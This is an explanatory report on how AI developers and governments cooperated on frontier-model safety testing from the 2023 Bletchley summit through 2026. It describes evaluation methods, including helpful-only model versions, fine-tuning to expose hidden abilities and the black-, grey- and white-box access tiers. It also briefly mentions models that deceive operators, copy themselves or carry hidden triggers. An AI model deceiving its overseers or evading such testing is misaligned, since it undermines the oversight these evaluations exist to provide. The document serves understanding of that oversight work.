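# Cooperation between AI developers and governments on safety: the 2023 initiatives and their results

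## What separates AI developers from governments on safety?

Companies that train the most capable AI models cooperate with governments on safety by showing them those models and sharing what they know about them. Most arrangements for doing this date from 2023 or later. By then, a handful of private companies had moved ahead of universities and states in building AI, while governments were still responsible for protecting the public from dangerous products. Three initiatives in 2023 tried to connect companies and governments: an international summit at Bletchley Park in England, an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and a proposal for an International Panel on AI Safety.

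All three concerned frontier AI. The British government's science office, GO-Science (2023), used the term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. One general-purpose model can write, program, translate and answer questions about chemistry, whereas older AI programs did a single job. Which models qualify as frontier AI changes as the technology advances. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in 2023 but has long since fallen behind. The term covers both models, which are the trained networks themselves, and systems, which are the products that companies build around them, such as chatbots. A developer is a company that trains frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta.

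In pre-deployment testing, a government body examines a model before its release. The testers try to find out whether the model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a chemical weapon, whether it can deceive its operators or copy itself to other computers, and how easily a determined user can get past its safeguards. At this stage, the developer can still add protections or delay the release. Adding protections is harder after release, and nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

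Governments have mostly obtained this kind of access through voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires a company to make or keep. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes AI risk management as still largely voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law.

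### Four gaps

A developer knows its model before anyone else does. OpenAI reported six months of safety research, risk assessment and revision before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, an example cited in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). No law required the company to show the model to government officials during those months. A company can also keep this head start indefinitely by using a model internally and never selling it. Of the 20 researchers who gave that study a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release.

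Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, worry about this kind of internal use because it does not produce the evidence that a public release does. After a release, customers complain, researchers probe the product, journalists write about it and competitors take it apart. Without those signals, regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which systems exist inside a company, what they can do or how staff use them. Governments oversee other dangerous industries more closely. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit trial plans and results to the regulator before and during testing. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but Kwon and Casper note that neither law demands the underlying test data or provides an independent check. Officials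 who want more have to know what to ask for, which they could learn only through closer oversight. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) found a "continued lack of visibility" in April 2026.

Governments need people who can interpret information about AI models, and in 2023 they were short of them. The technology investor Ian Hogarth chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce, a new British unit for evaluating the risks of these models. When he arrived in June, according to the unit's first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), the government department responsible for AI employed roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had paused a PhD to take the job. By September he had hired ten specialists. Hogarth told the House of Lords, in evidence for the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023), that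 hiring was difficult because private employers were offering such people ten times the money.

The gap in computing power was just as wide. Ben Brooks of the developer Stability AI told the same hearing that GPT-4 had cost roughly $100 million to train and develop. The Taskforce's entire initial budget of £100 million would have paid for little more than one such model. However, testing a model takes far less computing than training it, so a government can check a developer's work without matching its spending. The shortage of people eased, and the AI Safety Institute (2024), which grew out of the Taskforce, had more than 30 technical researchers after nearly a year. Of the four gaps, this is the one a government can do most to narrow with money and time.

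Only a government can legally force developers to hand over documents, fine them or forbid a sale, while a company's promise binds only itself. But a government may choose not to use this power. Britain launched its testing body, now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), as the AI Safety Institute at the 2023 summit. The UK government said in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the institute was not a regulator and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) observed in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI still has no legal power to make a company share a model. It relies on developers' goodwill, and changing that would take legislation.

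The United States has more direct power over most of the leading developers, but it has also preferred to request cooperation rather than require it. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Even the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, takes part on a voluntary basis. Its deputy director said that the agency wants access to "all" models but did not say which companies had joined (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

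The last difference is geographic reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces a count in which American organisations produced 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 and Chinese organisations 24.2%. The count includes influential and widely used models as well as the most advanced, so it is only a rough guide to the frontier. People use these models all over the world, however, and harm may occur far from the country where a company trained the model. Most governments are therefore responsible for the safety of users whose AI supplier is outside their jurisdiction. They could regulate what companies sell in their countries, but developers may stay out of a small market if its rules are too demanding.

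In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had finished their own review, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. The interruption was short, but Washington decided when it began and ended, and the institute's arrangements with the companies had little effect.

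### Why neither side can do the work alone

A developer that wants to know whether its new model would help a novice make a biological weapon can put thousands of questions to the model and score the answers. It will find it much harder to judge which missing piece of knowledge has held would-be attackers back so far, because many of the people who study that question work for the state and keep their findings secret. Government specialists know what to look for, but they need access to the model, preferably a version without the refusals that the developer trains into the public product. Otherwise their test measures the refusals as much as the underlying ability. Kwon and Casper note that developers often keep such "helpful-only" versions for their own research, and an outsider can get one only from the developer.

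Developers have already had to judge whether their models pose national security risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several of them released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons. Hogarth told the Communications and Digital Committee in September 2023 that companies had been trying to work out the national security implications of their software by themselves, with no connection to the state's experts on those threats. The UK government went further and maintained that only governments can run national security evaluations, since these require very sensitive knowledge.

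Not all safety testing requires state secrets. For example, ARC Evals, a non-profit, worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test whether their models could copy themselves and adapt without human help, and it needed no classified information to do so. The case for government involvement is strongest where a realistic test depends on classified knowledge of weapons or of hostile states' methods.

Trust is also an obstacle. Hogarth credited OpenAI with an earnest effort in GPT-4's system card, which summarised the company's safety tests, but thought it untenable for companies to keep "marking their own homework" as the technology grew more powerful. In late 2023, according to the UK government, most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, and neither governments nor anyone else outside could verify the results. The companies had no common standard for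 such tests and no clear channel for passing what they learned to government. Competition law and worries about intellectual property also discouraged them from sharing it with one another. A public body that several developers trusted could pass safety findings between them.

### Britain in mid-2023

The Taskforce began as a way to develop and spread AI in Britain, and only later became a safety tester. *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the UK government's announcement of 24 April 2023, calls it the Foundation Model Taskforce, after the general-purpose models that developers train on huge volumes of data. Ministers planned to spend the money on infrastructure and public-service procurement, so that Britain would have its own "sovereign" capabilities and adopt AI widely. The plan included safety, in good part because it would persuade the public and businesses to use the technology.

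The taskforce's emphasis had shifted by 18 June, when the government appointed Hogarth and made safety research a key focus for the months before the summit. On 7 September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its advisory board was meant to combine expertise in AI and national security. It included AI researchers such as Bengio, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the deputy national security adviser. Hogarth (2023) reported that by 30 October the research team had tripled in capacity and the Taskforce had 11 partner organisations.

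Some of those who questioned Hogarth in the Lords thought this too narrow. Baroness Harding noted that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth answered that security risks had to come first and that more members would follow. Brooks, whose company publishes open models and so had a stake in this, wanted public money spread well beyond frontier models from "two, three or maybe four companies" in the San Francisco Bay Area. But the small number of companies made it easier to get access, because a prime minister could reach agreement with most frontier developers in a few conversations.

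On 12 June 2023, Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes" (Sunak, 2023, *PM London Tech Week speech*). He said the access would help the government build better evaluations and understand the systems' opportunities and risks.

The phrase "early or priority access" is ambiguous. Early access suggests seeing a model before its release, but priority access could mean only getting it ahead of other users afterwards. Sunak named no models or dates, and did not say whether officials could examine a model's inner workings or only type questions into it. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* repeated the phrase six days later without explaining it, and The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and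 DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) said it was still unclear what type of data the companies had pledged to share. In September the Frontier AI Taskforce wrote of "deep model access", which sounds like much more. None of these texts explains how to check whether a company has kept its promise, or what happens if it has not. Because the promise was voluntary, it addressed the information gap but not the authority gap.

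### The three initiatives

Larger attempts followed over the next five months. In July, leading developers made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and four of them founded an industry body. The proposal for a scientific panel came in October, days before the summit.

| Date | Initiative | Founders | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit industry body | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | To advance safety research, identify good practice and share knowledge among companies and with governments |
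| October 2023 | International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS), a proposal | A group that included Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google | To give governments regular, independent scientific assessments of AI, on the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses published climate research |
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | The British government | To bring countries, companies and researchers together to assess the risks of frontier AI and work towards shared safety standards |

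## What did companies and governments agree at Bletchley Park?

The AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, governments signed a declaration about the risks of frontier AI. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and developers discussed testing new models before their release. Accounts of what the companies agreed to that day differ, even among documents that the British government published within days of the meeting.

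The UK government wanted a narrow summit. Its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) limited the agenda to the most recent advances in AI, whose risks were hard to predict and, in the government's view, urgent. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped plan the event, expected about 100 guests because the venue was small and he wanted a focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). About 150 attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

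The UK government's guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names 27 foreign governments, seven international bodies, 46 universities, research institutes and civil society groups, and 40 companies and related organisations. Half of those 40 had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent were also on the list.

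Most guests took part in the first day's eight roundtables, which covered subjects from weapons and loss of control to what national policymakers should do. In its programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government said only that on the second day Rishi Sunak would convene "a small group of governments, companies and experts" while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, met her foreign counterparts.

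### The Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They agreed that frontier models could do harm if someone misused them on purpose or if the models acted against their operators' intentions. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted that there was "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak called the declaration the first international statement on the nature of these risks (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

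The signatories promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in their own countries, which could differ according to national circumstances and law. They also promised to support an international network of safety research and to meet again in 2024. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, fairly describes the result as a statement of intent. No company signed the declaration. The governments wrote that developers of frontier AI had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing risks, but required nothing of them.

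China's signature on the declaration was the diplomatic achievement. Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology, signed for China. Some of Sunak's own MPs had objected to inviting China, but he argued that a serious strategy for AI safety had to include all the leading AI powers. He admitted that he could not be certain China would keep to what it had signed (UKTN, 2023). CSIS thought the declaration at least gave China and the other signatories a common language for discussing shared interests.

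### The companies' own policies

The British government had asked seven developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) to set out their safety policies in nine areas. One area was the control and auditing of training data, since removing some material can make a model less dangerous. The policies were published on 27 October, a few days before the summit, together with a government guide to good practice. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* states that the practices in the guide were not "government policy that must be enacted".

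The companies wrote these policies themselves, so outsiders could later compare each company's conduct with what it had said. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, a critical comparison on the Effective Altruism Forum, rated Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies best, Google DeepMind's much worse and Meta's far worse. It also called for governments to go well beyond company policies by limiting the computing power that developers may use and requiring risk assessments.

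Donelan chaired a roundtable on the subject on the first day. According to the UK government's summaries for 1 November, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the roundtable concluded that the policies needed to develop further within "months, not years", and that they were a baseline and governments still needed to set standards and regulate.

### The session on testing

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement Britain issued as chair of the summit, sets out the second day's agreement on testing. It lists 11 governments, counting the European Union as one: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China's delegation was absent that day and did not put its name to the agreement, according to a Reuters report published by the Inquirer, *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing to help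 manage risks*.

The statement also names ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Accounts at the time gave different totals. Clifford announced an agreement with "eight major AI companies", Infosecurity Magazine reproduced his post beside a list of nine, and CSIS counted seven. Counting Google and its subsidiary DeepMind as one company and leaving out xAI gives Clifford's eight, but none of these accounts explains why the totals differ.

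Participants "recognised the importance of bringing together" governments and developers to test the next generation of models. They "acknowledged" several responsibilities, most of which fall on governments. Developers are responsible for devising and running safety tests and for fixing the weaknesses they find. The statement does not require them to give a model to a government. Companies that deploy AI systems and the people who use them share responsibility for safe use.

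Governments took on more, recognising an "increasing role" in ensuring that someone outside the company evaluates frontier models before and after deployment. They planned to invest in their own testing capacity, share results with other countries where a model would be available, and work towards common methods and, "in due course", common standards. Most of these promises are qualified by phrases such as "depending on their circumstances" or "where sharing can be done safely".

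One qualification affected Britain in particular. Each government's role in external testing applies to models "developed within their countries", and American companies built most of the leading ones. On this wording, the US government had the first claim to oversee OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, while Britain had the first claim to few besides Google DeepMind's. The statement adds that governments remain responsible for protecting citizens wherever a model is in use. It does not settle which country's testers should go first, an issue that arose again in September 2026 when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to make Britain's institute wait.

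Several things that a working arrangement would need are missing:

- **Timing.** No company has a date by which it must provide a model, and testers have no guaranteed number of days or weeks with one before release.
- **Access.** Testers might get the public chatbot, a version without its trained refusals, or the model's internal workings. The statement does not specify which.
- **Results.** A company has no duty to delay a release or add safeguards if testers find something dangerous.
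- **Refusal.** Nothing happens to a company that declines to take part.

The kind of access evaluators have greatly affects what a test can show. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* points out that evaluators who do not know what is in a model's training data will find it very hard to assess whether the model has unforeseen dangerous capabilities. An evaluator who can only type in questions and read the answers could therefore fully honour the agreement and still miss such capabilities. The statement's only milestone was for Britain's new institute to have its evaluation process ready in time for the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024.

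### Four official accounts

The Chair's general summary and Sunak's closing speech both went further than the testing statement. A week later Paul Scully, the minister for tech and the digital economy, gave the House of Commons a written statement on the summit. A colleague repeated it in the Lords as UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The UK government produced all four accounts.

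| Account | Testing before release | The companies' part |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, statement on safety testing, 2 November | External tests "should be conducted before and after" deployment, and governments have a growing role in seeing that they happen | They "recognised the importance" of collaboration and "acknowledged" a responsibility to run tests of their own |
| UK government, Chair's general summary | Countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release | They would "support" independent testing of their next models; Britain "welcomed commitments" to let its institute test before deployment |
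| Sunak, closing speech, 2 November | Governments and companies reached a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing before release | They agreed to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had to their models |
| UK Parliament, ministerial statement, 9 November | Attendees reached "a joint agreement" on testing before and after release | They would "support" independent testing, and Britain "welcomed commitments" to let its institute test before deployment |

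The wording matters because a company can recognise the importance of working together without agreeing to let officials test its models. The first account suggests that the companies endorsed a principle, while the other three suggest that they agreed to open their models to the British government.

However, the stronger accounts amount to only one piece of evidence that the companies committed themselves, because the ministerial statement reproduces much of the Chair's summary almost word for word, including the sentence about "commitments". The Chair's summary also cites the testing statement for the plan that countries and companies had agreed, but the testing statement contains no commitment by a company to provide a model.

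Other government texts from the same day fall in between. In the press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, the UK government announced that companies and countries had agreed on a role for governments in "seeing that external safety testing of frontier AI models occurs". Sunak called this a "historic agreement" in the same release. The announcement is close to the testing statement, but uses "agreed" instead of "recognised".

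Many readers took the strongest account of the agreement as fact. The law firm Pinsent Masons told its clients in *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* that government officials would examine the companies' models. CSIS wrote that seven leading developers had "committed to pre-deployment testing" at the British institute.

### Did the companies make a promise?

The companies may have promised access in conversation, without anyone publishing the terms. Sunak had dealt with their leaders in person since at least May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic came to Downing Street, as TIME's *Ground zero for AI safety* (2025) recounts. In his closing speech he welcomed the agreement of "the companies here today", and it would have been odd for him to invent an agreement while their executives were at the summit. Ministers then reported commitments to Parliament,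 where they have a duty to correct mistakes. The press also reported that day that the companies had agreed to deeper access, but one of these reports, an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald, attributes the claim to Sunak.

The word "deepen" also fits this reading. It implies that some access already existed, presumably under the promise of "early or priority access" that Sunak had announced in June. But that promise was unclear about whether officials would see models before release, so the companies could have agreed to deepen access without settling that question.

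The other possibility is that politicians announced more than the companies had agreed. Sunak had staked much of his reputation on the summit and needed a result. The companies' executives were much more careful than he was. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* quotes several of them, and none mentioned giving the institute a model before release. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection looked forward to working with the institute, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to "partnering closely". Nick Clegg of Meta offered help with benchmarks for evaluating models. Brad Smith of Microsoft went furthest, with "committed to supporting the new Institute".

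The institute's founding paper makes a firm promise seem less likely. In it, the UK government noted that companies had pledged to give the Taskforce priority access, and wrote, "We will seek that these companies will also provide access for the Institute". The government would have had little reason to write this if it had just secured that access. The sentence remained when officials updated the paper in January 2024.

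The public record is not enough to settle the matter. The UK government's summaries for 2 November, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), cover three ministerial roundtables but not the leaders' session on testing. The AI Safety Newsletter reported in 2024 that the commitments had "fallen through", but it relied on Sunak's announcement as evidence that they existed.

The companies probably told Sunak that they would let the institute test future models in some form, since ministers repeated the claim in several places and the companies' published statements did not contradict it. But they probably did not agree on which models, how early or with what access. If so, a company that later released a model without showing it to the institute would have gone against the spirit of the agreement without breaking any specific term.

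Even a clear promise would have been voluntary, as The Independent reported. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said in the British government's press release that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". According to the Chair's summary, several participants suggested giving the commitments a legal footing in due course, or treating a model as dangerous until its developer had proved it safe. Others wanted governments to begin testing during training, well before release. The summit left all of these ideas to later meetings.

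Sunak argued in a speech on 26 October that governments should wait because they did not yet understand the technology well enough to write sensible laws for it. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* quotes the speech. He expected binding requirements to become necessary at some point. Elon Musk, whose company xAI took part in the testing session, also advised governments not to rush into legislation, Reuters reported. The opposition Labour Party, by contrast, promised on the last day of the summit that, in government, it would require developers to submit new models for independent testing.

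### The AI Safety Institute

Britain's most concrete contribution was the AI Safety Institute, today's AISI, which it launched on 2 November. The institute took over the Taskforce's research team, its chair, Ian Hogarth, and its advisory board. The government intended the institute to be permanent and promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The government also gave it priority access to a £300 million network of public supercomputers.

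The founding paper gave the institute three jobs: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic safety research, and to pass information between companies, governments and the public. The institute's first evaluations were to cover misuse, safeguards, loss of human control, and effects on society such as bias, manipulation and damage to democracy.

The paper acknowledged that such tests have limits. Models would not pass or fail them, and the institute would never certify a system as safe, but its findings could still act as an early warning.

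The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute on 1 November, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards. CSIS expected the American institute to write technical guidance that federal agencies could build into their rules, and the British one to concentrate on examining new models and on research. Britain agreed to work with the American institute and with Singapore.

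Sunak saw the institute as a way to ensure that companies were no longer the only ones testing the safety of their models. He still held this view in May 2026, when he told The Star that checking the companies' work "is the job of democratic institutions" (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). The companies helped the institute get started by publicly welcoming it, but they did not give it a right to see their models. Whether it saw them before release depended on what each company later agreed to.

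### Criticism of the guests and the agenda

More than 100 organisations and individuals called the summit "a missed opportunity" in an open letter published two days before it opened. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International and the main American and European union federations.

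Critics of the summit wrote that the people whom AI affected most had little part in it, while the companies that built frontier systems were helping to shape the rules for those systems. They also thought the agenda was "overly focused on speculation" about remote catastrophes. They argued that AI was already harming people, for instance when an algorithm got them fired or a lender's software profiled them unfairly by postcode. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group added that British public bodies were using automated systems that exposed citizens to error and bias.

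Clifford replied, in written comments that Tech Monitor reported, that a summit on frontier risk should include the developers of the most powerful models. He denied that the large companies were trying to shut out smaller competitors. He wanted closer scrutiny of companies whose systems might be dangerous, which would leave those with a narrower focus free to innovate. Sunak defended the agenda by saying that people did not need to lose sleep over the most extreme risks, but that the consequences would be incredibly serious if those risks came about.

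The complaint about the agenda was partly right, since the agenda, discussion paper and testing session all concentrated on frontier models. But a first-day roundtable on harm to society concluded that frontier AI already posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The testing statement covered "societal risks" as well as national security, and the institute's first priorities included bias and discrimination. The Chair's summary recorded that participants disagreed about which risks should come first, and that work on one kind of risk did not rule out work on another.

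The guest list also partly supports the critics. Universities, research institutes and civil society groups outnumbered companies, and two of the letter's signatories, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, had places. But the list included no trade unions. Stephanie Hare, writing in RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, also noted the absence of children's rights organisations and of experts on policing, health care and finance, fields where some of the worst known cases of bias had occurred. The government had arranged four preparatory events with other organisations, but she did not think these could replace a seat at the summit.

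Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology policy at University College London, had warned that the summit might exclude civil society, but on the first day he told PoliticsHome that he was "pleasantly surprised" by the range of voices. An academic quoted by the University of Oxford (2023) called Bletchley a good start, but wanted a broader conversation that the existing technology giants could not capture.

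Civil society had a smaller role on the second day. The Chair's summary mentions civil society representatives at that day's talks with leaders and developers, but the testing statement lists only governments and companies as participants.

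## Have governments been able to test models before release?

Government bodies have tested frontier models before release since at least early 2024. At first only one company allowed it. By the end of 2026 such testing was routine in Britain and the United States, and five leading developers had testing agreements with the US government. What testers learn varies by model, because the company decides what to give them and for how long.

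### How a government test works

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which covers the institute's first year of work, is the fullest public description of the process.

The institute's staff start work before a model arrives. They look out for systems that are likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, using the amount of computing power used in training as a rough guide. They work out how someone might use such a system to do harm, and design questions and tasks based on that. If they are worried about an inexperienced attacker, for example, they write the questions a beginner would ask, and may take some from recorded conversations between real beginners and AI systems. Because the release may be close by the time the institute gets access, the staff also approve their methods and draft the report in advance.

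AISI cannot require companies to provide their models, so it has to reach an understanding with each one. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), works under agreements with individual developers. CAISI is the Commerce Department's testing centre and the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. By October 2026 its name had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

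The United States added a second route to pre-release testing in 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before they release such a model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes.

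AISI asks for both the version of a model that the public will use and a "helpful-only" version without trained refusals. It also asks to switch the product's other safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples that the testers choose. Before and during the test, AISI staff want to talk to the company's own testers about what the model can do, which protections the company plans and what its internal tests found.

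Both sides have secrets to protect. The institute gives each developer and each test a code name, and staff see only what they need for their work. The testers want a guarantee that the developer will not record their questions, because it could use them to train a later model to do well on the tests.

The institute aims to begin with automated tests, which take a few days, or one to two weeks including the time staff need to check and write up the results. In some tests, the model answers large sets of questions, and a second model marks the answers against criteria written by human experts. In others, the model has software tools and must find a piece of data, the "flag", hidden in a target computer system. If the scores are surprising or worrying, specialists spend another week or two trying to get the model to show more of its abilities and to get past its safeguards. A big jump in ability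 requires several weeks of work, which may include a trial of whether people do better at a task with the model's help than with existing tools such as an internet search.

The testers report to the developer before release, and the developer decides what to do about the findings. Only some of the results become public. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some on unreleased advanced models. The announcement names none of those models. Some secrecy is reasonable because the findings can include trade secrets and instructions for doing harm, but it means outsiders often cannot tell whether a government has tested a given model.

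### What each kind of access can reveal

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) ranks access by how much of a model outsiders can see.

| Access | What testers can do | What they can find | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None before release | Use the public product | Weaknesses in the product as sold | Abilities that safeguards conceal, and any danger in time to prevent it |
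| Black-box | Question the unreleased model and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning | Dangerous abilities and some ways past the safeguards | Rare behaviour, and hidden triggers that set off harmful behaviour |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word, and fine-tune the model | More exact estimates of ability, and abilities that safety training has hidden | Behaviour that shows up only in a full internal examination |
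| White-box | Inspect and alter the model's internal workings | Dangerous behaviour that questioning never brings out, and internal signs of traits such as dishonesty | Least of all, but the developer runs the greatest risk of losing its secrets |

Testers can easily miss rare behaviour if all they can do is ask a model questions. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, but a product with millions of users could produce it every day. With grey-box access, the tester can check how likely the model is to give that answer without waiting for it to appear.

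Charnock and colleagues class the helpful-only version as black-box access, because the tester still only asks questions and reads answers. Testers can use this version to learn what the model could do for someone who had got past its safeguards, and the public version to learn how hard that is.

Fine-tuning can show whether safety training removed an ability or only hid it, since a little further training may bring a hidden ability back. This test is especially useful for open-weight models and others that customers can fine-tune, because an attacker could do the same.

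AISI therefore asks for some grey-box access, but not for full (white-box) access to the model's internal workings. White-box access would make it easier for an outsider to reconstruct or steal the model. Charnock and colleagues think developers could reduce that risk by letting evaluators work on company premises, or through an interface that keeps the model on the company's own servers.

Testers also need information that they cannot get by questioning the model. If they know which subjects a developer left out of the training data, they can guess where the model is probably weak. If they have the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its product, they can tell whether an instruction caused a refusal. They can also use a company's internal test results to check whether they have missed something, but companies do not always share those results in full. OpenAI once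 gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own.

The last limit is time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 working days for most outside evaluations. AISI and Apollo, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. On AISI's timetable, that is long enough to run the automated tests, but hardly long enough to check and report the results, and too short for the longer expert work. The American order would allow much more time, but its 30 days are a maximum. In July 2026, some testers complained that they had far less time than before, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

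Longer tests also risk missing the version the public gets, because the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime. AISI has considered doing most of its work on an earlier, similar model, but does not yet know how similar the two would have to be.

### From one developer to five

In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given AISI a model before release. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote in its newsletter's summary of the story that Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving the institute time to test it. OpenAI and Meta had not shared their models early either. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". He added that Anthropic was working with the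 institute on how governments might do it.

Some of the newsletter's readers doubted that the companies had ever promised early access, and one suspected that Politico had misreported the story. But none of them named a second company that had given early access.

The institute gave a more favourable account of its first year, reporting that it had published results for four language models from major companies and carried out "several pre-deployment tests". It was writing some months after Politico, and access had probably improved by then, so the two accounts do not conflict.

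Formal agreements helped governments test models. On 2 April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share access to them, according to the AI Safety Institute (AISI). An American company might therefore satisfy both governments with a single arrangement. The two institutes had begun joint testing by the time AISI described its first year. In August 2024 the American institute announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, MeriTalk reported. The Trump administration later renegotiated both agreements to match its own priorities.

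UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems within about two years, including some that were already on sale.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as the Guardian reported the same day. Together with Anthropic and OpenAI, five companies were now taking part. Meta was not one of them, although Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier developer was.

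The American agreements provide for deep access in some respects. Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST, and officials can test them in classified environments. Specialists from other parts of government may take part, so a test can draw on secret knowledge that no company has. NIST does not disclose how much time the testers get. The agreements also cover testing after release, so NIST's total of more than 40 evaluations may include some that CAISI carried out then.

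The White House has not published its framework for cyber tests, and outside government only the participating companies have seen the details. These companies include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to the AI Now Institute.

### What access has produced

On 30 April 2026, AISI published an evaluation of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), a version of the model solved one of the institute's complex "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It also had the highest success rate for the amount of text it generated across various tasks it carried out on its own.

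Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, argued before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that the newest models' hacking abilities were in line with long-standing trends and should have surprised nobody. One of his examples was a programming benchmark on which researchers had forecast a score of 87% by early 2026. Anthropic reported an only slightly higher score of 93% for its Mythos model.

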